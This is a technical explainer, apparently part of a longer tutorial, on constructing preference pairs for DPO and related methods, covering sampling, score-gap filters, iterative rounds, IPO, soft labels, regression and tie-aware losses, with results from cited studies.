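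### Does the source of the answers matter in theory?

The maximum-likelihood argument for RSO is incomplete, because DPO learns from comparisons, and under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that A beats D does not depend on which model wrote them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given unlimited data and some chance of sampling every answer, DPO's best policy does not depend on the sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under those conditions, pairs from $\pi^*$, the reference model or an unrelated model all lead to the same policy.

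Any advantage of one source over another must therefore come from limited data or from preferences that break the Bradley-Terry assumption. When data is limited, comparisons between answers the trained policy will rarely give provide little information about the answers it will give often. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO as a method for predicting preferences between the kinds of answers that were compared, and notes that accurate predictions alone do not show that the policy writes better answers.

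The assumption fails, for example, when preferences are circular. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data cover all three comparisons equally, the best DPO can do is give the three answers equal implicit rewards. If nearly every comparison is between A and B, A's implicit reward ends up about 0.85 above B's. More data of the same kind will not remove the difference. A fixed scorer also breaks the assumption, because the same answer in a given pair wins every time.

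To study the effect more closely, Chen and colleagues turn to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Its best policy has an explicit formula. If $\mu$ is the distribution from which the compared answers come, and beta has the same role as before (the paper uses its inverse), the formula is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]\right).$$

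This is the formula from DPO's derivation with the reward replaced by the answer's average win rate against sampled answers. That win rate depends on how often each answer is sampled. If the four sky answers are sampled equally often, A wins 76% of its comparisons and B 59%, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. If better answers are sampled more often (A 60%, B 25%, C 10%, D 5%), the win rates fall to 62% and 40%, and the gap between A and B grows from 17 to 22 percentage points. With equal reference probabilities and a beta of 0.1, the best policy gives A 5.6 times B's probability in the first case and 8.7 times in the second.

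Sampling more of the better answers can therefore separate the leading answers more sharply, but it reduces variety. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO under certain conditions on the preferences. For DPO, they show only that a small shift towards more even sampling, or towards the lowest-rated answer, reduces a weighted average of the gaps between implicit rewards.

### Best against worst

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest needs no acceptance rule. For the sky prompt, this makes A the preferred answer and D the rejected one. UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, is an example. According to *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), several models answered each prompt, an automatic process scored the answers on several dimensions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. The DPO loss does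 not use the other answers.

A wide score gap makes the label more likely to be correct. If the scores in the sky example are right, judges will prefer A to D far more reliably than A to B. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared three ways of making DPO pairs for image generators from four scored images per prompt. DPO learned fastest and had the best final results with the pair that had the widest score gap. It did worst with the narrowest gap, and using all six pairs fell in between.

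These results come from groups of four. A developer might expect further gains from more samples, since the best of 200 answers should be better than the best of five.

### When more samples make the pairs worse

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with four models. Two were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which they first fine-tuned on conversations, and the other two were the ready-made instruction-following versions of the same models. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers to each prompt, taken from UltraFeedback, using the model about to be trained. They then scored the answers with the reward model ArmoRM and applied DPO to pairs made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers, on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.

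With five samples per prompt, the method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 23.75% to 45.23% and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 17.63% to 30.96%. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B roughly doubled their win rates, to about 16%. Taking more samples did not steadily improve the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was 46.88% with 20 samples, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved slightly before it declined, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7B tended to decline and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B fluctuated.

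To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked seven by score: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs and trained four starting models on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models.

In most cases, the best pairs had a chosen response scoring two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected response scoring two below. These pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five samples. When the rejected response instead scored one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before training.

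A repeat with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, covering 11 of the pairings, shows the pattern:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Two standard deviations below mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| One below | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| At the mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| One above | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Two above | 28.42 | – |

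The rejected answer's reward score can be anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it with little effect on performance. Performance drops if the rejected answer scores nearly as high as the chosen one or has the lowest score in the group.

The second drop is harder to explain. Best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the pairings examined, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They also make a theoretical argument that the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of samples, so the DPO loss flattens out and provides little signal. But this argument uses the scorer's rewards in place of the implicit rewards in the DPO loss. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, however far apart its scores are.

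A more plausible explanation is that the worst of several hundred answers is often abnormally bad. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores of sampled answers sometimes include extremely low outliers. If these are broken or off-topic answers, the policy can quickly learn to tell them apart from good ones. The loss then falls, but the policy has mainly learned to avoid failures it rarely produced. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in these experiments.

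Based on their findings, Xiao and colleagues propose using the worst of 5 randomly chosen samples as the rejected answer and the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen one. Increasing $n$ then improves the chosen answer without making the rejected one more extreme. All four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Results were similar with a second reward model, although the gains levelled off.

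They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The rule may still work because answers one and two standard deviations below the mean gave similar results in the table.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. With 400 samples, the new selection method reached 49.1%, compared with 45.2% when the same researchers paired the best and worst of five samples. But SimPO had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, so the new method gained less than one point over that result while using 80 times as many samples. On ordinary win rate and on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, it beat SimPO's published DPO results by 2 to 3 points.

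### Minimum margins

Many recipes add a filter that drops pairs whose scores are too close. For the sky answers, a minimum gap of 1.5 would keep A over C, A over D and B over D, and discard the other three pairs. With best-against-worst selection, the filter removes any prompt whose answers all scored about the same.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model family, describes a typical set of filters. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model, had another language model score them and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer a certain length.

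In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rephrase self-critical explanations of bad events. They averaged four ratings from 1 to 5, required the chosen response to score at least 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and removed near-duplicates with very high word overlap. Removing near-duplicates may also reduce likelihood displacement, but word overlap, like the edit distance Razin and colleagues tested, may miss many of the pairs that cause it.

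The exact threshold may not matter much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum gap from one to five points in an iterative method whose candidates include answers from a stronger teacher model. Raising the gap cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a gap of three. Another run with a gap of two but other settings changed reached 43.9%, so those settings mattered more than the threshold. The study had no run without a filter, but it cites earlier work in which filtering beat training on all pairs.

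Qi and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps, but they measure the gap in implicit rewards. They use a model already trained with DPO to compute the implicit rewards of both answers in each pair, then select the 10% of pairs with the smallest difference between chosen and rejected. They train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant, on these pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent. The Llama model scored 2.57% before training.

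| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with smallest implicit gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

The tenth of the pairs selected for their small gaps matched or beat the full dataset. Some of this has little to do with difficulty, because a random tenth came within 1.3 points of the full dataset every time and beat it on Skywork. Still, the small-gap pairs beat the random ones by roughly one point on all four datasets. Qi and colleagues attribute this to DPO's gradient, which gives such pairs more weight.

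The two kinds of filter can be combined. A large gap between the scores means that the label is probably right, and a small gap in implicit rewards means that a model trained with DPO still doesn't separate the two responses well. Pairs with both properties should be the most useful, since their labels are reliable and the model can still learn from them. Selecting for small implicit gaps alone risks collecting mislabelled pairs, because a wrong label also makes a pair look difficult. Qi and colleagues sort pairs by the signed implicit gap, so the pairs that the first model ranks in the opposite order to their labels come first.

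### Fresh samples and repeated rounds

UltraFeedback's answers come from a range of models, while the answers in Xiao and colleagues' experiments come from the model about to be trained. The latter are on-policy when training starts, but become less so as training changes the model.

Training on an answer from an earlier version of the model or from another source can lower the DPO loss without affecting what the model writes. Suppose training raises the probability of a chosen answer from one in a billion to one in a million. Its log-ratio is then 6.9. This large increase lowers the loss and reduces the pair's weight in later steps, but the model will still almost never give that answer. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for models that process images, makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot teach a model answers its reference model would never produce. Language models give every answer some probability,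 so in practice this is a matter of degree.

Online DPO avoids the problem by making new pairs throughout training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which, at every step, the current policy writes several answers per prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst become a pair, and the DPO loss updates the policy. This requires the sampling and the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, but not the additional network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Iterative DPO is a compromise that uses less compute. Developers produce a large batch of pairs, train on it, and then repeat with the updated model.

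The evidence mostly favours fresh samples. In the RSO experiments, using the model's own answers greatly improved dialogue, although the labels changed at the same time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO on fresh samples outperformed DPO on fixed data and improved steadily with each round, while some existing methods got worse. The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that combining fresh samples with a carefully designed set of fixed data can reach the goal in two rounds, so older data may still be useful. Actively selecting fresh pairs may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection in online DPO under a fixed budget for labels and training, and found random selection hard to beat.

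Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but some prompts need fewer samples than others. Wan and colleagues start with three answers per prompt, estimate the mean and spread of their scores, and keep sampling only while the expected improvement in the best score from one more sample exceeds a set threshold. They tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over seven rounds of DPO. Accuracy was comparable to using a fixed 16 samples per prompt, and the number of samples needed fell over the rounds.

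Repeated rounds also carry a risk if developers replace the reference model each time, because the penalty then limits drift within each round but not the total drift. Suppose each round reaches the best policy for the sky scores at a beta of 1, starting from equal probabilities. With a fixed reference model, A's probability is 63.5% after the first round and stays there. If the trained policy becomes the next reference model, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ applies again in every round, and A's probability rises to 85.9% after two rounds and 94.8% after three. The policy after $k$ rounds is the same as the policy after a single round with beta divided by $k$.

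Chen and colleagues analyse such loops for IPO and find similar behaviour for DPO. When preferences follow a consistent order and grow stronger the further apart two answers rank, as in the Bradley-Terry model, fully refreshing the reference model makes the policy collapse, putting all probability on the top answer. Mixing in the original reference model prevents this, but the policy can still become very concentrated if beta is low, most samples come from the current policy, or the reference model follows that policy closely. If preferences are circular, the policy may keep shifting from one answer to another indefinitely.

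They tested these predictions in simulations based on human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, using 4,924 sets of four answers with consistent rankings and 118 with circular preferences. Stronger feedback from the current policy made the probabilities more concentrated in the consistently ranked sets and made them swing more widely in the circular ones. The simulations updated four probabilities over 3,000 rounds and did not train a language model, so they do not show how soon these problems would appear in a real system. The proposed safeguards are a higher beta, a reference model that stays close to the original, and some data from sources other than the current policy.

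## What a pair loses when a fixed scorer labels it

Turning scores into DPO pairs discards the distance between the two scores. It also removes the occasional wins for the weaker answer that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, because a fixed scorer always picks the same winner. Losing these reversals does more harm than losing the distances, because the reversals keep DPO from raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's without limit.

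### Order without distance

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* illustrates the first loss with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The three pairs that include the first image have gaps of at least 0.8. The other three have gaps of 0.05 or less, which may be only noise in the scorer. DPO gives all six pairs the same weight at the start, so half of the training signal comes from orderings that may be accidental. That share can grow, because DPO later gives more weight to pairs the policy still ranks wrongly, and arbitrary labels are hard to learn.

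Requiring a minimum score gap removes the worst of these pairs, but widening the gap further may help only a little. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the chosen answers fixed and widened the score gap, and the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

### Labels that never reverse

Suppose a share $p$ of the labels for a pair favours the first answer, and let $m$ be the margin between the two implicit rewards. The average DPO loss is

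$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the sky answers, that is a margin of 1.0 for A over B and 3.2 for A over D. A share of 0.99 gives 4.6 and a share of 0.999 gives 6.9. At $p = 1$ the margin is infinite.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how this affects beta. Beta normally balances a finite difference in reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the difference is infinite, the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of beta. They tested this in a small simulation with three possible answers and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every beta they tried.

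A developer with a scorer can avoid this problem, because the scores are finite. At a beta of 1, the best policy for the sky scores gives A a probability of 63.5%. If the developer instead uses the same scores to label all six pairs and trains DPO to the minimum of its loss, A gets 100%. Azar and colleagues argue that conventional RLHF avoids this even with one-sided labels, because developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards never reach the infinite values that would fit such labels perfectly.

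A fixed scorer always gives the same pair the same label, and human labels can also hide disagreement about a pair. If 80% of people prefer one answer and three people judge the pair, all three will pick that answer 51% of the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair. But people also contradict each other on similar pairs, which should hold the margins down as long as the model generalises across pairs.

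### When early stopping hides the problem

The loss has no minimum at any finite margin, but margins grow more slowly as they get larger, so they appear to settle in a run of ordinary length. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, if each step changes the log-ratio difference in proportion to the gradient, the number of steps needed to reach a margin $m$ is proportional to $m + e^m - 1$. Reaching a margin of 6 therefore takes about 18 times as many steps as reaching 3.

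Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show the effect in a real translation model in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, and trained with DPO on the best and the worst. On new pairs of the same kind, the average margin was 8.2 with a beta of 0.1, 9.5 with 0.5 and 10.0 with 1. Dividing by beta gives average log-ratio differences of 82, 19 and 10. Because the margins were similar in all three runs, a larger beta did restrain the policy more. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that beta can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it approaches.

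The margins were still far too large. A margin of 8.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.97%. When Chen, Yang and colleagues gave the same models two translations with nearly identical scores, the models mostly predicted a preference close to 0% or 100%.

Training also has to stop at the same point for every pair. In the calculation above, when the faster of two pairs reaches a margin of 3, a pair that learns a tenth as fast has reached only 0.86, and the faster pair need not be the one with the wider score gap. Fisch and colleagues find a similar conflict in a simplified language model that ignores word order. There, DPO moves probability from the chosen answer to strings that repeat the token that most distinguishes it from the rejected one. This happens faster when the two answers are alike, so stopping early enough to prevent it in those pairs leaves more distinct pairs undertrained.

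Early stopping therefore works best in short runs, with a validation measure the developer trusts. On the Reddit summaries of Pipano and colleagues, two passes through the data were already too many.

### The policy that the pairs describe

Pan and colleagues derived DPO's best policy directly from the data, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ appears as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, then

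$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, but counting pairs gives the same result. For two answers $y$ and $y'$, the pair with $y$ chosen turns up with probability $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$ and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. The share in which $y$ is the chosen answer is therefore

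$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y') + \pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. DPO fits that reward, and putting it into the formula for the best policy gives the theorem. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and beta is 1, the reference probabilities cancel and the best policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers.

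Now suppose a developer samples $n$ answers from the reference model and takes the best as the chosen answer, then samples a separate batch of $n$ and takes the worst as the rejected one. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below $y$, and assume no two scores are equal. For $y$ to be the best of its batch, the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Best-of-$n$ selection thus multiplies the reference probability of $y$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and worst-of-$n$ selection multiplies it by $n(1-u)^{n-1}$. The reward implied by the pairs is

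$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} = (n-1)\,\ln\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

With $n = 5$, an answer that beats 90% of the others has an implied reward of 4 × ln 9, or about 8.8. That reward is the same whether the scorer put the answer a hundredth of a point or a hundred points above the median. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives a version that allows for ties, and it too uses only the share of answers scoring below $y$ and the share scoring no higher than $y$. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) similarly find in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-$n$ sampling is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward that keeps the order of the answers.

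The table applies the theorem to the sky answers, again with equal reference probabilities. The figures use the exact probabilities because the same answer can occur several times in a batch here.

| Answer | Score | Implied reward, n = 2 | Implied reward, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.95 | 6.66 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.92 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.51 | −1.92 |
| D | −1.2 | −1.95 | −6.66 |

Lowering D's score to −100 would not change any of the implied rewards. Larger batches widen the gaps between them, which has much the same effect as a smaller beta. The reward also grows without limit as $u$ approaches 1. With continuous scores, the formula gives a proper probability distribution only if beta is greater than $n-1$, which is 4 for batches of five. Pan and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.03 to 0.1. At such values, the optimum concentrates on the very highest-scoring answers.

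The theorem does not hold when both answers come from the same batch, as they do in most recipes. With separate batches, the rejected answer sometimes outscores the chosen one, in 1 pair out of 252 for batches of five and 1 out of 6 for batches of two. These reversals keep the difference in implied reward between any two answers finite. Within one batch, the best answer always outscores the worst, so two given answers appear in only one order and DPO's optimal margin is infinite. The formula would still give the same finite rewards, because $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the same in both set-ups. Outside DPO, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* makes the general point that when the two answers in a pair depend on each other, one needs their joint distribution, not just their separate distributions.

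Ordinary comparisons also break the assumption, because a judge compares both answers before choosing one. If the sky answers are sampled equally often and given Bradley-Terry labels, applying the theorem to the win rates given earlier (76% for A and 59% for B) puts A's reward about 0.8 above B's, but the gap at DPO's true optimum is 1.0. The formula fits best when the chosen and rejected answers come from separate sources, such as human-written answers and the model's own.

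### IPO: a finite target

Several changes to the loss or the labels give DPO a finite target for the difference between the two log-ratios, restore some of the information about how far apart the two scores were, or do both. The table shows the difference that minimizes each loss, with beta set to 0.1 and each pair considered separately.

| Method | A over B | A over D |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed scorer | no limit | no limit |
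| IPO | 5 | 5 |
| DPO with a margin in the loss | no limit | no limit |
| DPO with soft labels | 10 | 32 |
| Regression on scores | 10 | 32 |

Azar and colleagues trace DPO's problem to the log-odds function, which turns a win probability of 1 into an infinite reward. Their alternative, IPO, avoids this because its reward is an average win rate, which can never exceed 1. To get a loss that works on labelled pairs, they let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios and fit it to the label divided by beta. Each pair counts twice, once in the order chosen-rejected with a label of 1 and once in reverse with a label of 0. The two squared errors, $(h - 1/\beta)^2$ and $h^2$, are smallest together halfway between the targets, so the loss becomes

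$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

With IPO, beta again controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model. If there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 99.3% at a beta of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 51% at 10. DPO gives it 100% at all three values.

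IPO does not recover the distances between scores, because its target margin in implicit reward is 0.5 for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the signal from pairs with a true margin below 0.5 and weakens it for pairs with a larger one. Training on all six sky pairs does a little better, recovering the answers' ranks but not their scores. The six log-ratio targets of 5 cannot all be met at once, and the best compromise spaces the answers evenly, with A's log-ratio 2.5 above B's and 7.5 above D's.

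A finite target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can be zero while the rejected answer is still more likely under the policy. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a log-ratio difference of 5 still leaves the rejected answer about 20 times as likely. Arguably, the penalty is meant to allow this, because long answers have much lower probabilities than short ones, and reversing every such order would require moving the policy far from the reference model.

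### Using the scores again

Soft labels replace the all-or-nothing choice of a winner with a probability. The developer computes $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ from the two scores and uses the average loss given earlier, with weight $p$ on the order that puts the first response ahead and $1-p$ on the reverse. The optimal margin then equals the score difference, so a beta of 0.1 gives the log-ratio differences of 10 and 32 in the table.

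A difference of 10 multiplies the likelihood of A relative to B by about 22,000. That large a change follows from the original objective at that beta, but a developer who wants a smaller one can raise beta to 1, which lowers the targets to 1.0 and 3.2.

The scores must be on the right scale for this to work. A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores are on that scale by construction, but a judge's marks out of ten are not necessarily. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) have a language model rate chains of reasoning from 0 to 1. They count a gap of 0.3 as strong, but the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a win probability of 57%. If people preferred the better chain 80% of the time at that gap, the developer would need to multiply the scores by about 4.6 before applying the formula.

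Mohsin and colleagues also argue that DPO recovers the score differences exactly. Their proof requires labels that follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring chain must sometimes win. Their training pairs always mark the higher-scoring chain as chosen, so the proof does not cover them. They observe that the learned implicit rewards rise roughly in line with the scores, but a finite training run could produce that pattern even if the loss has no optimum.

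A more direct approach is to drop the labels and fit the score difference itself. Fisch and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2\right],$$

where $h$ is again the difference between the two log-ratios. It doesn't matter which answer comes first, so nobody has to mark one as chosen. They prove that if the reference model can produce every answer and the pairs cover all of them, the minimum of this loss is the best policy for the original objective, reward minus the KL penalty. The proof does not need the Bradley-Terry model. They treat IPO as the special case in which the reward only records which answer was chosen. The scorer needs to rate each stored answer only once, before training starts, so the training itself runs much like DPO.

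Soft labels and regression have the same targets, but errors affect them differently. Score gaps of 6 and 8 give soft labels of 0.998 and 0.9997, so a soft-label loss barely distinguishes them. Regression gives that two-point difference the same weight as the difference between gaps of 0 and 2. Soft labels should therefore work better if the scorer sometimes gives a broken answer an extremely low score, while regression uses more of the information in scores that are accurate even at the extremes.

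### Margins and ties

Adding a margin $\Delta$ to the loss is a smaller change to DPO. It replaces $\log \sigma(m)$ with $\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ can grow with the score gap, as it does in ODPO. If $\Delta$ equals the score difference and both pairs have an implicit margin $m$ of 1.0, A over B has a gradient weight of 0.5 and A over D has 0.9, so training pushes harder on the pair with the wider gap. The loss then reflects the size of the score gap, but increasing $m$ still always lowers it, so DPO still has no stopping point.

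Ties help with that by adding pairs whose best margin is zero. Developers usually throw such pairs away. Chen, Yang and colleagues instead replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that allows a third verdict. In the version by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. The probability that answer 1 wins is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha),$$

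where $\alpha$ is the threshold, and whatever probability the two possible wins leave over goes to a tie. They set $\alpha$ to ln 3, about 1.1, so that equally good answers tie half the time. For A against B, this gives 48% for A, 11% for B and 42% for a tie. For A against D, a tie has a probability of only 10%. A second version, by Davidson, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

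The test used the best and worst of the 32 translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. The table shows the average margin on new pairs, plus or minus the standard deviation, for a beta of 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
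| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Plain DPO has to treat one of the two tied translations as the winner. Adding those pairs kept the policy closer to the reference model but made its translations worse, and the same happened on Reddit summaries. With the tie-aware losses, quality was about as good as with DPO on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. A developer with a scorer can easily get tied pairs by choosing answers whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. The labels then keep some information about the score gap, but only whether it is below the threshold.

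### Regression against DPO and IPO

Fisch and colleagues compared regression with DPO and IPO on Reddit summaries. They trained one reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and used it to relabel every pair, so the labels came from a fixed scorer. They then built training sets of 30,000 of these pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, to imitate data with a misleading link between length and quality. For regression, they trained a second reward model on each set and used its scores as targets. They also tested a version with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, and one with five reward models that differed in how length affected their scores.

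The regression methods did about as well as DPO and IPO on data without the added bias, and significantly better on biased data, particularly with the penalty. The researchers tuned beta separately for each DPO variant, with values from 0.01 to 100, and selected models on validation data. The similar results without the added bias suggest that careful tuning and early stopping can make up for most of the harm from labels that never reverse.

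The gain on biased data does not show how much a developer would benefit from keeping the original scores, because the regression targets came from a reward model trained on the same labels as DPO, not from the judge that produced those labels. The gain must have come from first fitting a smooth, finite reward to the labels, which is close to the regularisation that Azar and colleagues credit to conventional RLHF.

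## Pairs in which even the better answer is weak

Unlike the procedures described so far, the one Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) present in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* doesn't need scored answers. They take one answer from a small model and another from an even smaller model of the same family, mark the larger model's answer as chosen, and train with DPO. The trained model can match or outperform both. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model even when imitating the chosen answer would make it worse.

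### Learning from a difference

The idea grew out of a test with UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed all answers by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. They trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what was left. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

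In a more controlled test, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. They then trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
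| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate answers with three headings lowered its heading count, because it already wrote more than three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the count to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. This scores as a huge improvement on the test, but the answers are useless as writing. The model learned from the pairs to add headings but not when to stop, as happens whenever every label favours the same side.

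The next test used general quality instead of a countable feature. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts to supply the chosen answers, and the 3B model answered the same prompts to supply the rejected ones. No chosen answer could be better than what the 8B model already wrote. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. With the labels reversed, DPO lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence because they differed only in which answer was marked as chosen.

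### Model size in place of a scorer

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3. The Tülu 3 developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. They used GPT-4o to score the answers, and the scoring alone cost about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. The developers used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

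The replacement kept the prompts and the starting model. In its most successful version, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen answer and the 1.5B model of the same family wrote every rejected one, without any scoring step. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o later rated samples of the chosen answers at an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the Tülu 3 data. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

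| Training data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | several models | 63.0 |

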